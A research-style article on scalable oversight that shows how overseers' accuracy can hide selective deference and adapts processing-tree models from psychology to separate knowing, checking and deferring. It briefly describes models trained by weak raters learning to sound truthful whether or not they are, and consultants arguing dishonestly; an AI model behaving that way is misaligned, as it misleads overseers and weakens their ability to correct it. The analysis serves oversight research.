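# Separating genuine verification from selective deference in human oversight experiments

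## Why a right verdict does not show that the overseer checked

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it as the ability to give models reliable labels, reward signals or critiques, and to keep doing so once the models reach roughly human level. It is needed because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model towards outputs that rate well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful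 whether or not it is.

In experiments that test oversight methods on people, an overseer (or judge) decides whether an AI's answer is right, and researchers usually report how often the overseer is right. But an overseer can be right without examining the AI's answer at all, so the percentage of right verdicts doesn't show whether the overseer checked.

### Three kinds of experiment

Any such experiment needs someone other than the overseer who knows the right answer. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a design she called sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then try to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgements. For example, people with no medical training would try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor or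 the medical literature, and doctors would be involved only at the end, to score the result. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this last step in their own experiment and scored people against an existing answer key.

In a debate, two advisors argue for opposing answers and the overseer picks one. The method relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Michael and colleagues ran debates on questions about short stories that the advisors had read and the overseer had not. The advisors could show the overseer brief quotations from the story, and the overseer decided when to end the debate.

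Consultancy has a single advisor, who argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of training from human feedback, in which the model is actively dishonest whenever its answer is wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tests open consultancy, in which the advisor argues for whichever answer it prefers, so it is right as often as the model is.

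In an assistance study, a person answers questions or checks answers with an AI's help. In Bowman and colleagues' study, participants chatted with an unreliable assistant about hard multiple-choice questions. Kenton and colleagues liken this set-up to open consultancy.

How well an overseer can score without checking depends on the experiment's design. In ordinary consultancy, an overseer who always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50%, no better than chance. In open consultancy or an assistance study, an overseer who always accepts the model's answer is as accurate as the model.

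### Four routes to a right answer

An overseer who reaches the right verdict may have known the answer before the AI offered any help. They may have checked, which here means reaching a verdict by testing the answer or the claims behind it, so that the verdict depends on whether those are true. They may have deferred, meaning they adopted the AI's answer without testing it. Or they may have guessed correctly.

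*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to illustrate what checking requires. An AI states that the maze has a way through. Given only that statement, a person can solve the maze from scratch, take the AI's word or ignore it. If the AI also draws a path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's statement but cannot refute it, since a faulty path does not prove that no good path exists.

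With two possible answers, the routes lead to these verdicts:

| Route | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Right | Right |
| Checking, done well | Right | Right |
| Deferring | Right | Wrong |
| Guessing | Right half the time | Right half the time |

When the AI is right, the overseer could have reached a right verdict in any of the four ways. Looking only at questions the AI gets wrong rules out deference, but an overseer who already knew the answer and one who checked the AI's answer would still produce the same results. To tell these two apart, a researcher needs a separate measure of what the overseer knew beforehand.

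### Beating both the person and the AI without checking

A person and an AI can together do better than either one alone without scrutinising each other's work, as a small calculation with made-up numbers shows.

Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of a set of two-option questions and guesses at the rest. Alone, they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65%. The AI scores 70%. Now let the person answer what they know and copy the AI on everything else:

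0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

Selective deference lets the pair score 79%, well above either party alone, without anyone testing a single claim. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data in *Confirmation bias*. They note that it can outperform both parties even if the overseer can't assess a model's arguments or spot when the model is likely to be wrong.

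The sum assumes that people can tell which questions they know, and that their knowledge is independent of the AI's errors, so that the AI is still 70% accurate on the questions they don't know. If the person knows a share *k* of the questions and the AI's accuracy is *a*, the pair scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*a*, which equals *a* + *k*(1 − *a*). The gain over the AI is therefore *k*(1 − *a*), the share of questions that the person knows and the AI gets wrong. Here that is 0.30 × 0.30, or 9 percentage points.

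Without independence, the gain is still that overlap, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 30 points. It is 0 if the person can answer only easy questions that the AI also gets right, and 30, bringing the pair's score to 100%, if the person can answer exactly the questions the AI gets wrong.

Human and model errors overlap in practice. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 safety-related questions, taking the most common answer of three raters as the human one. The people were right on 62.5% of questions and the model on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the model wrong on about 22% of questions, but the actual figure was 12.7%. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated. Choosing between the two answers could therefore add at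 most 12.7 percentage points to the model's score. Reaching that limit would require choosing correctly every time, even where the right human answer may have been a lucky guess that the raters had no reason to prefer.

Selective deference also makes people less accurate on the questions the AI gets wrong, which the average doesn't show. In the worked example, the person alone is right on 65% of these questions, but on only 30% after seeing the AI's answers, because they give up their lucky guesses. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found this pattern in data from 1,621 people who saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not converse with it. On average, people with advice did better than both unaided people and the AI. Nearly all the gain came from deferring when the AI was right, and on every item the AI got wrong, people with advice did worse than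 people without it.

The same analysis gives a reason to think deference does not explain every such result. In a second dataset, 667 people who could converse with a language model improved on their unaided scores. They improved even on questions the model could not solve alone, which copying the model's own answer would not produce.

### What happens as the AI improves

If the AI's accuracy in the worked example rises from 70% to 95%, the pair's gain over the AI alone falls from 9 points to 1.5 (0.30 × 0.05). The pair now scores 96.5%, which looks like excellent supervision, but nearly all of that score comes from the AI's own accuracy.

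A second imaginary overseer knows none of the answers in advance but checks every one. This person accepts 85% of the AI's right answers and rejects 65% of its wrong ones. When each question has only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

| Overseer | AI accuracy | Overseer's accuracy | Share of AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective deferrer | 70% | 79% | 30% |
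| Checker | 70% | 79% | 65% |
| Selective deferrer | 95% | 96.5% | 30% |
| Checker | 95% | 84% | 65% |

At 70%, the two have indistinguishable scores, although one catches more than twice as many errors as the other. At 95%, the checker scores lower than the other despite catching more errors. The checker also does worse than the AI alone, because the checker rejects more good answers than bad ones.

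Supervision depends on the catch rate. A selective deferrer's catch rate equals *k*, the share of questions whose answers they already know, and the oversight method does not raise it. Scalable oversight concerns tasks where *k* is small. On questions nobody knows the answer to, *k* is zero, and the overseer approves whatever the AI answers. Developers who train on those verdicts reward wrong answers as well as right ones. For a similar reason, Recchia and colleagues think selective deference is unlikely to scale to very powerful systems.

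Checking may also get harder, so the 65% in the table may be too high for a strong model. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that a more capable system's mistakes are harder to detect because its outputs are more convincing. AI help does not necessarily keep the catch rate up either. In one of Shi and colleagues' conditions, a model split each task into parts and suggested answers to most of them. Overall human accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% unaided, but on questions the comparison model got wrong, it was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% unaided. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference, but a study that reported only overall accuracy would have recorded a modest success.

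### Why agreement does not measure reliance

Frequent agreement with the AI does not by itself identify a deferrer, because most of that agreement can occur without the person seeing the AI's answers. If the same 65% person and 70% AI answered independently, they would give the same answer on 56 questions in 100, both right on 45.5 and both wrong on 10.5. The selective deferrer, who sees the AI's answers, agrees on 91.

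*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the final answer follows the AI, given that the person's own first answer was different. Reliance is undefined when the two answers match. The selective deferrer initially disagrees with the AI on 44 of 100 questions and switches to the AI's answer on 35 of those 44, a reliance level of about 80%.

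This measure requires a record of the person's first answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 20 had people answer once before the advice and again after it. Eight of the studies reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched. Raees and Papangelis object that neither figure reflects whether the AI was right.

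Guo and colleagues split the score a person loses into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The other comes from following it on the wrong questions, measured against an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI exactly as often but picks the best occasions. The second part is closer to what an oversight researcher wants to know, but it doesn't distinguish checking an answer from already knowing it, because someone who recognises an error from memory can choose when to follow the AI just as well as someone who works it out. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest also recording behaviour, such as which sources people open and what follow-up questions they ask.

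### When deferring is the sensible choice

An overseer who defers is not necessarily making a mistake. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading reliance that researchers often confuse. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person follows either the AI or their own judgment, whichever they should expect to do better, regardless of the outcome.

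They favour the second. Outcome grading depends on facts that nobody has at the time. Two loan applicants with identical files can get the same recommendation, and if one repays and the other defaults, accepting the advice is graded as appropriate for the first and inappropriate for the second. In another of their examples, a person has historically been 60% accurate and an AI 99.999%. An unsure person who defers has acted sensibly, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

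As Fok and Weld note, someone who always defers to the AI because of its track record can only match its score. The selective deferrer does better by also considering whether they know the answer to each question. In the worked example, they trust themselves on the 30 questions they know and the AI on the 70 where they would have a 50% chance of being right on their own. This is faultless on all 100 questions when graded by strategy, but 21 of the 70 count as over-reliance when graded by outcome. They did not have to check anything to receive either grade.

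An overseer can also check well and still score poorly. Fok and Weld imagine two people who can always tell whether an AI is right. Working alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time. Both people accept its answer when it is right and otherwise solve the problem themselves, which brings their accuracy to 82% and 55%.

A participant whose only aim is right answers therefore has good reason to defer whenever the AI is more likely to be right, and the reason gets stronger as the AI improves. When the AI is 95% accurate, the checker in the table scores 12.5 points lower than the selective deferrer. Fok and Weld regard strategy-graded reliance as the better goal for ordinary decisions, but doubt that a person who blindly trusts a superhuman AI provides any meaningful oversight of it.

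## A model from psychology: measuring reliance on recognition apart from knowledge

Psychologists have faced a similar measurement problem in a much simpler task. Participants see the names of two cities and say which has more inhabitants. Separately, they say which names they recognise. When people recognise only one city of a pair, they usually choose it. Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that they follow a rule called the recognition heuristic. Under this rule, someone who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value and ignores anything else they know about it.

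A person might pick Milan over an unfamiliar Italian town because they recognise the name, or because they know Milan has an international airport, so the choice alone does not show that they used this rule. Hilbig (2010) points out in *Precise models deserve precise measures* that someone who never relies on recognition alone could still choose the recognised city every time, if their other knowledge always favoured it. The raw rate of choosing the recognised city therefore tends to overstate use of the rule, just as an overseer's rate of agreement with an AI overstates deference.

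*One-Reason Decision Making Unveiled* (Hilbig, Erdfelder and Pohl, 2010) presents the r-model, which was built to separate reliance on recognition from knowledge. The model is the closest worked precedent for separating deference from knowledge in an overseer's verdicts.

### Three trees and four probabilities

The r-model is a multinomial processing tree, which treats each response as the end of a branching path of hidden steps. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along its branches, and the probability of a response is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it. Researchers use such trees when different mental processes can produce the same answer. *Remembering others' knowledge* (Ülker and Bodemer, 2026) used them to separate memory from guessing in 168 people who had to recall how much a study partner knew about various topics. When memory failed,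 people guessed too high for a partner introduced as an expert and too low for a novice.

The r-model has one tree for each kind of pair:

- **Both cities recognised.** Recognition cannot decide between them, so the person uses knowledge and is right with probability *b*.
- **Neither recognised.** The person guesses and is right with probability *g*.
- **One recognised.** With probability *r* the person relies on recognition alone and chooses the recognised city, which is the larger one with probability *a*. With probability 1 − *r* the person does something else and is right with probability *b*.

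"Something else" covers every other way of choosing, including weighing recognition together with other facts. The pairs with one recognised city have four possible outcomes:

| City chosen | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised | Right | *ra* + (1 − *r*)*ba* |
| Recognised | Wrong | *r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*) |
| Unrecognised | Right | (1 − *r*)*b*(1 − *a*) |
| Unrecognised | Wrong | (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)*a* |

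Two paths lead to each choice of the recognised city. In the top row, the person either followed recognition and happened to be right (*ra*), or used knowledge and correctly chose the same city ((1 − *r*)*ba*). Only one path leads to each choice of the unrecognised city, because someone relying on recognition alone would never choose it, and these choices make it possible to measure *r*.

Adding the top two rows gives the raw rate of choosing the recognised city: *r* + (1 − *r*)[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]. If *a* is 0.75 and *b* is 0.70, the part in square brackets is 0.60, so someone who never relied on recognition alone would still choose the recognised city 60% of the time.

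### Estimating the probabilities

Wickelmaier and Zeileis reproduce the response counts from some of these experiments in *Multinomial Processing Tree Models*, the manual for their fitting software. In one condition, participants compared pairs of world cities. They recognised only one of the two cities in 1,084 pairs, and chose that city in 945 of them, or 87%. The estimates below are calculated from those counts.

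The recognised city was larger in 817 of these pairs, and people wrongly chose the other city in 77 of them (9.4%). According to the table, this share should equal (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*). The recognised city was smaller in the remaining 267 pairs, and people rightly chose the other city in 62 of them (23.2%), a share that should equal (1 − *r*)*b*. Adding the two shares cancels *b* and gives 1 − *r* = 0.33, so *r* is about 0.67. People relied on recognition alone in roughly two-thirds of the pairs, well below the raw rate of 87%.

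Dividing 23.2 by the sum of the two percentages gives *b* = 0.71. When people recognised both cities, they answered 462 of 666 pairs correctly, which gives a separate estimate of 0.69. Estimating a single *b* from both kinds of pair assumes that knowledge is equally accurate in each. The calculation also assumes that, when people recognise only one city, their knowledge is equally accurate whether recognition misleads or helps.

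Fitting software estimates all the parameters together by maximum likelihood. For any candidate values of *r*, *a*, *b* and *g*, the trees give a predicted probability for each of the eight outcomes. The log-likelihood is the sum of each outcome's count multiplied by the logarithm of its predicted probability, and the software searches for the values that maximize this sum. For these counts, the estimates are about *r* = 0.68, *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.70 and *g* = 0.52.

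The EM algorithm is one way to find them. It uses the current parameter values to divide each count among the paths that could have produced it, updates the parameters from the divided counts, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. Here it attributes about 556 of the 740 right choices of the recognised city to recognition alone and the other 184 to knowledge. This split is an estimate for the whole set of responses and doesn't show which path produced any individual answer.

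The usual test of fit is G², which is twice the sum, over all outcomes, of the observed count times the logarithm of the observed count divided by the predicted count. It is zero when the predictions match the data exactly. The r-model has five free outcome probabilities and four parameters, which leaves one degree of freedom. For these counts G² is about 0.2, below the 3.84 threshold for a misfit at the usual 5% level.

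The pairs with one recognised city are enough to determine *r*, *a* and a value of *b*, so the model's fit tests only whether that *b* matches the value from pairs with two recognised cities. A good fit therefore can't show that people went through the steps in the tree.

The two values may not always match, because people compare two known cities in one kind of pair and a known city with an unknown one in the other, as Frosch, McCloy and colleagues (2014) note in *Time to Decide?*. When they asked participants which city was larger, the r-model fitted well, and *r* was 0.54 although people chose the recognised city 85% of the time. When they asked which city was smaller, *r* was 0.14 and the fit was much worse, with a G² of 3.82. Allowing two values of *b* and fixing *g* at 0.53 cut G² to 0.01. This improvement is weak evidence for the revised tree, because with its own *b* the recognition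 tree has as many parameters as free outcomes and can match almost any counts. It is more reassuring that *r* changed only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12.

### Does *r* measure reliance on recognition?

Since the fit test can't settle this, researchers have checked whether *r* changes when reliance should change. Hilbig reports that *r* was substantially higher when experimenters told participants to use the heuristic. In the counts that Wickelmaier and Zeileis reproduce, *r* rises from about 0.68 to 0.82, while the raw rate rises only from 87% to 92%.

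People should also rely less on recognition when it is a poor guide. In *Within-person adaptivity in frugal judgments from memory* (Filevich, Horn and Kühn, 2017), 99 people judged the same pairs of cities twice, once for population and once for distance from Dubai. The recognised city was the right answer in 77% of the population pairs but only 45% of the distance pairs. People chose it 87% of the time when judging population and 64% when judging distance, and *r* fell from 0.79 to 0.22. The estimate of *b* hardly changed, at 0.64 for population and 0.67 for distance, as it should if the model separates recognition from knowledge.

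Hilbig also tested the measure on simulated people whose strategies he knew. He created 11 datasets of 1,000 people each. The share who always followed recognition when they could ranged from 1% to 99% across the datasets. The others followed a second cue about the recognised city, which stood in for knowledge. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Simulated conditions | Average error of raw rate | Average error of *r* | Largest error of *r* |
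|---|---|---|---|
| No slips, typical cues | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| People sometimes slip | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Slips, very accurate recognition, weak knowledge | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Slips, recognition and knowledge correlated | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The raw rate was badly wrong throughout. The estimate of *r* was least accurate when recognition and knowledge usually favoured the same city, because non-users then chose the unrecognised city less often and looked more like users. This made the estimate too high, mainly when few people really used the heuristic.

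Even an accurate *r*, Filevich and colleagues note, could represent how heavily people weigh recognition against other information rather than how often they switch to a separate strategy. Glöckner and Bröder (2014), in *Cognitive integration of recognition information and additional cues in memory-based decisions*, report that in their earlier study, models in which people weigh all the cues together best described 77.5% of participants.

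### Recognition with and without further knowledge

The original r-model treats recognition as all or nothing. In *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use*, Castela, Kellen and colleagues (2014) extended it to distinguish cities whose names people merely recognised from cities they knew something more about. This let them test three accounts of why people choose recognised cities:

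- On the original theory, people ignore further knowledge, so *r* should be the same for both kinds of city.
- On the inhibition account, further knowledge can overrule recognition, so *r* should be lower when people have some.
- On the memory-state account, people favour whichever city they have the stronger memory of. Cities they know more about tend to be ones they are surer of recognising, so *r* should be higher for them.

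The extended version, the r\*-model, has six trees: three for pairs with two recognised cities, two for pairs with one, and one for pairs with none. It has separate values of *r* and *a* for the two kinds of recognised city. Another parameter, *k*, is the probability that someone who recognises both cities chooses the one they know more about, whatever that knowledge is.

Castela and colleagues fitted the r\*-model to 16 published datasets on city size, and it passed the G² test at the 5% level in 12. They considered the four misfits tolerable because large samples make even small discrepancies significant, and none of the four exceeded a stricter threshold that allowed for this. As with the r-model, the test mainly concerns knowledge, because its two degrees of freedom come from assuming that *b* is the same for pairs with one recognised city as for pairs with two.

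On average, *r* was 0.77 when people had further knowledge of the recognised city and 0.57 when they only recognised it. It was higher with further knowledge in all 16 datasets, as the memory-state account predicts and contrary to the inhibition account. Castela and colleagues also compared versions of the model using a score that rewards fit and penalises flexibility. The version with all the memory-state predictions scored best in 12 datasets. In three more, the best version had a higher *r* with further knowledge but the same recognition validity *a* for both kinds of city. In the remaining dataset, from an experiment in which people had to answer quickly, the best version had equal values of *r*, as the original theory predicts. The mean of *k* was 0.47, so people often chose the better-known city even when they recognised both. *Further evidence for the memory state heuristic* (Castela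 and Erdfelder, 2017) reports additional support from the speed of recognition.

The simulations give some reason for caution about the gap between 0.77 and 0.57, because part of it could come from bias in *r*. Recognition of a city and knowledge about it usually both suggest that the city is large. If this agreement is stronger for cities people know more about, some choices based on knowledge will look like reliance on recognition, and *r* will be too high for those cities. The simulated bias was small, however, when many people used the heuristic.

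### When people differ

The calculations above pool everyone's responses as though they came from one person, which can mislead when people differ. Suppose two people each judge 100 pairs in which they recognise only one of the two cities, and both have a *b* of 0.70. One always relies on recognition, and the city she recognises is the larger 90% of the time. The other never relies on recognition alone, and the city he recognises is the larger 60% of the time. Their average *r* is 0.50.

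Together they choose the unrecognised city in 18 of the 150 pairs where recognition is right and 28 of the 50 where it is wrong. With *b* fixed at 0.70, the 18 choices imply that *r* is 0.60 and the 28 imply that it is 0.20. The best-fitting single value is 0.39, well below the true average, and G² is about 8, so a researcher would reject a model that describes each person perfectly. This happens because the person who relies more on recognition also has the more accurate recognition. Pooling can also make estimates look more precise than they are, since many answers from one person carry less information than the same number from different people.

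Fitting the model to each person separately avoids this but needs many responses per person. As a compromise, hierarchical models give each person their own parameters but assume that these come from a common distribution, and estimate the parameters and the distribution together. Someone with few responses gets estimates closer to the group average.

Two versions are common for processing trees. In the beta version, each parameter varies between people according to its own beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and the parameters are independent. The latent-trait version converts the probabilities to an unbounded scale and gives them a joint normal distribution, so they can be correlated. Filevich and colleagues used the latent-trait version and found that people with more accurate knowledge of city populations tended to rely less on recognition. They also found that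 people who relied more on recognition for population tended to do so for distance, although nearly everyone relied on it less for distance.

TreeBUGS, a free package for the statistical language R, fits both versions. A researcher supplies the tree's equations and a table of each person's response counts, and TreeBUGS estimates the model's parameters for individuals and the group and checks how well the model fits. Schmidt, Erdfelder and Heck (2022) explain how to use it in *Tutorial on Multinominal Processing Tree Modeling*.

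The choice of estimation method usually makes little difference. Singmann, Heck and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Parameter Estimates in Cognitive Models*, compared pooled, separate and hierarchical estimates for nine tree models, using 164 datasets with 13,956 participants. The estimates differed by less than 0.04 on average, but by as much as 0.97 in the worst case. Singmann and colleagues recommend hierarchical models as the default, but warn that these usually assume a distribution with a single peak, which can hide distinct groups. If some overseers always defer and others never do, a hierarchical model may pull the estimates for both groups towards the middle.

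### From cities to overseers

In an oversight experiment, the AI's answer can replace the recognised city as the cue that people may follow blindly. Then *r* is the probability that the overseer defers, and *a* is the AI's accuracy, which researchers already know from the answer key. Researchers would still need separate information about what overseers know. In the city task, this comes from pairs in which people recognise both cities, since recognition can't help them choose. Questions that overseers answer without the AI could provide the same information.

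However, the r-model's branch for everything other than recognition is too broad for oversight. A feeling of recognition gives a person nothing to test, but an AI's argument contains claims and quotations that an overseer can check. The model would group an overseer who rejects an answer from memory with one who finds the mistake by checking, both under 1 − *r*.

The steps also come in a different order. In the r-model, a person either relies on recognition or goes on to use knowledge, whereas a selective deferrer consults their knowledge first. A processing tree for overseers has to represent the deferrer's order and include a separate branch for checking.

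The assumptions about *b* are also harder to defend. Shi and colleagues found that people and AI models tend to make mistakes on the same questions, so an overseer's knowledge is likely to be weakest where the AI is wrong. In Hilbig's simulations, a similar overlap between recognition and knowledge made *r* too high. Here, the overlap could make independent agreement look like deference. An AI's argument can also change what the overseer believes, for example by persuading them to abandon a correct answer, so their accuracy on unaided questions may not equal the accuracy of their knowledge after reading the argument.

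## A processing tree for overseers: the equations and what they can identify

A processing tree for overseers can follow the selective deferrer's order, with a checking step added after knowing and before deferring. Suppose each question has two options and the overseer sees the AI's answer before choosing. With probability *k*, the overseer already knows the right option. If they don't, they successfully check the AI's answer with probability *v* and learn whether it is right. If they neither know nor check successfully, they defer with probability *d*. Otherwise they guess, and are right half the time.

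*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a process model of checking in AI-assisted judgment, but no published study appears to have fitted a tree like this one to an oversight experiment. The estimates below are therefore illustrations, calculated from published percentages or made-up numbers.

### Three equations and their solution

The tree needs three measurements: the overseer's accuracy without the AI (*U*), their accuracy with the AI when it is right (*R*), and their accuracy with the AI when it is wrong (*W*). Adding up the branches that end in a right verdict gives:

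*U* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2

*R* = *k* + (1 − *k*)[*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 + *d*)/2]

*W* = *k* + (1 − *k*)[*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *d*)/2]

When the AI is right, an overseer who neither knows the answer nor checks is correct with probability (1 + *d*)/2, because deferring always works and guessing works half the time. When the AI is wrong, only guessing can succeed, so the probability is (1 − *d*)/2.

The first equation gives *k* = 2*U* − 1. The other two are easier to solve through the error rates. Adding them gives 2 − *R* − *W* = (1 − *k*)(1 − *v*), the share of questions on which the overseer neither knows nor checks. The difference between the two accuracies, *R* − *W*, is that share multiplied by *d*. So:

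*d* = (*R* − *W*)/(2 − *R* − *W*)

*v* = 1 − (2 − *R* − *W*)/(2(1 − *U*))

Rearranging the sum also gives *R* + *W* − 1 = *k* + (1 − *k*)*v*. Statisticians call *R* + *W* − 1 Youden's index and use it to judge diagnostic tests. In this tree it equals the share of questions on which the overseer either knows the answer or checks successfully, so it doesn't depend on how often the overseer defers on the rest. An overseer who accepts everything has an *R* of 1 and a *W* of 0, which gives an index of 0, the same as for someone who tosses a coin every time.

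The two imaginary overseers from the earlier comparison, who both scored 79% with a 70% accurate AI, now look quite different:

| Overseer | *U* | *R* | *W* | *k* | *v* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective deferrer | 65% | 100% | 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Checker | 50% | 85% | 65% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The equations recover the selective deferrer's parameters exactly, but they give *d* = 0.40 for the checker, who checks every answer and never defers. The tree has no branch for a check that gives the wrong verdict, so the equations treat those mistakes as failures to check, followed by a mixture of deferring and guessing.

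Overall accuracy alone isn't enough to recover any of this. If the AI is right with probability *a* and Youden's index is *Y*, the overseer's accuracy is 1 − (1 − *Y*)[1 − (2*a* − 1)*d*]/2. When the AI is right more than half the time, accuracy rises with deference as well as with knowledge and checking. When the AI is right exactly half the time, as in ordinary consultancy, *d* drops out and accuracy is (1 + *Y*)/2.

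### An example: advice on used-car prices

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an AI's verdict, which was right on 12 of the 16 according to three car experts. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Some saw written explanations, and some saw both additions.

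The task fits the two-option assumption. It had only two verdicts, and half the cars were overpriced, both among those the AI judged correctly and among those it got wrong. Even someone who always guessed "overpriced" would therefore have been right half the time in each group.

| What people saw | Accepted right advice (*R*) | Rejected wrong advice (*W*) | Youden's index | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
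| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Separate verdicts added | 72.1% | 36.3% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Explanation added | 71.8% | 40.0% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Both added | 77.4% | 35.4% | 0.13 | 0.48 |

Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest, mostly because *d* rose from 0.27 to 0.48. Youden's index barely changed, and the rise in *d* alone would have added 4.6 of the 5.1 points. Mishra and colleagues also conclude from the raw rates that the fuller displays made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong. Even with the fullest display, people scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the AI's advice.

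*d* rose by about 0.21, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.10 if every judgment is independent. Youden's index changed by 0.01, with a similar margin. So the study gives good evidence that deference rose, but it can't rule out a modest change in knowing or checking. The index is imprecise mainly because each condition had only 240 judgments of wrong advice.

In the same study, the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed on half the listings. The AI was right on 75% of listings whether or not they agreed, so agreement was no reason to trust its advice. When the display showed that the verdicts agreed, people accepted right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). On those listings *d* rises from about 0.36 to 0.58, and the index falls from 0.08 to 0.05. Where the verdicts conflicted, revealing them changed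 almost nothing, with *d* staying near 0.27 and the index going from 0.15 to 0.16.

### Measurements the tree cannot do without

All four conditions in the car study included AI advice, so we can't tell how much of the 0.12 came from checking. If people would have scored 50% without the AI, *k* is zero and all of it came from checking. If they would have scored 56%, their prior knowledge accounts for all of it. A score of 56% is plausible, since the participants had experience of buying or valuing used cars.

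An unaided condition would settle this, but testing the same people in both conditions creates another problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposed protocol for such experiments, starts with a round of unaided judgments but warns that this round already exposes people to verification. That practice may change how they later work with the AI. Randomly assigning different people to the aided and unaided conditions avoids this problem, but then *k* can be estimated only for the group.

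Trials on which the AI is wrong are just as necessary. An overseer who knows 30% of the answers and scores 93% when the AI is right may have either checked or deferred on 80% of the remaining questions, and guessed at the rest. On questions the AI gets wrong, an overseer who checked would still score 93%, but one who deferred would score 37%.

Wrong answers become scarce as models improve. With a 95% accurate AI, a session of 16 questions contains fewer than one wrong answer on average, so researchers have to collect far more data, select questions the AI fails, or plant errors.

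### What the equations count as checking

Checks can give the wrong verdict, so attempts and successes need separate treatment. Suppose the overseer attempts to check a share *t* of the questions they don't know, and each check gives the right verdict with probability *s*, whether the AI is right or wrong. The equations then return *t*(2*s* − 1) for *v*. This is 0.30 for someone who checks 30% of these answers perfectly, 60% with 75% accuracy, or all of them with 65% accuracy. An oversight researcher would give these three people different help, but can't distinguish them using *U*, *R* and *W*.

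The estimate of *d* is also wrong in this case because its denominator includes the failed checks. The formula (*R* − *W*)/(2(1 − *U*)) still gives the share of unknown questions on which people defer, but only if checks are equally reliable on right and wrong answers. The checker in the first table accepts 85% of right answers but rejects only 65% of wrong ones, and this leniency produced a *d* of 0.40 for someone who never deferred.

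A check can be weak even when the overseer performs it perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) separates this weakness from human error. Its analysis borrows from interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited verifier. In the paper, *q* is the largest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* is the smallest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every incorrectly performed check passes, so a false claim gets through with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

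Their running example is a conference organiser whose AI has drawn up a schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser picks one requirement at random, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and compares the times with the original records. If the schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, the check finds the conflict one time in 20, so *q* is 0.95.

Now suppose an organiser knows nothing about the schedules in advance, makes one such check on each and never slips. They accept every good schedule and reject 5% of the bad ones. The tree's solution is *v* = 0.05 and *d* = 1, which describes an overseer who almost always defers, even though the organiser checked every schedule and the check simply finds very little.

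Repeating the check lowers the chance of accepting a bad schedule, but each repetition also gives the organiser another chance to reject a good one by mistake. If the organiser performs each check correctly at least 99% of the time, a schedule must pass 60 checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad one below 5%. The analysis then guarantees only a 55% chance of accepting a good schedule, even if the AI always supplies the right records.

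Zhang and colleagues also give a case in which several small checks work better than one large one. Multiplying two matrices in full is an exact test of an AI's answer, but under their assumptions a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so up to 6.2% of wrong answers could get through. Five quick randomised tests, each of which a wrong answer passes at most half the time, lower that limit to 3.3%, while the guaranteed chance of accepting a right answer falls only from 93.8% to 91.1%. These figures rest on assumed mental effort rather than data from people, but they show why *v* alone is a poor guide to what needs fixing. If *q* is high, the checks need to be stronger or more numerous, and if *c* is low, they need to be easier for people to carry out reliably.

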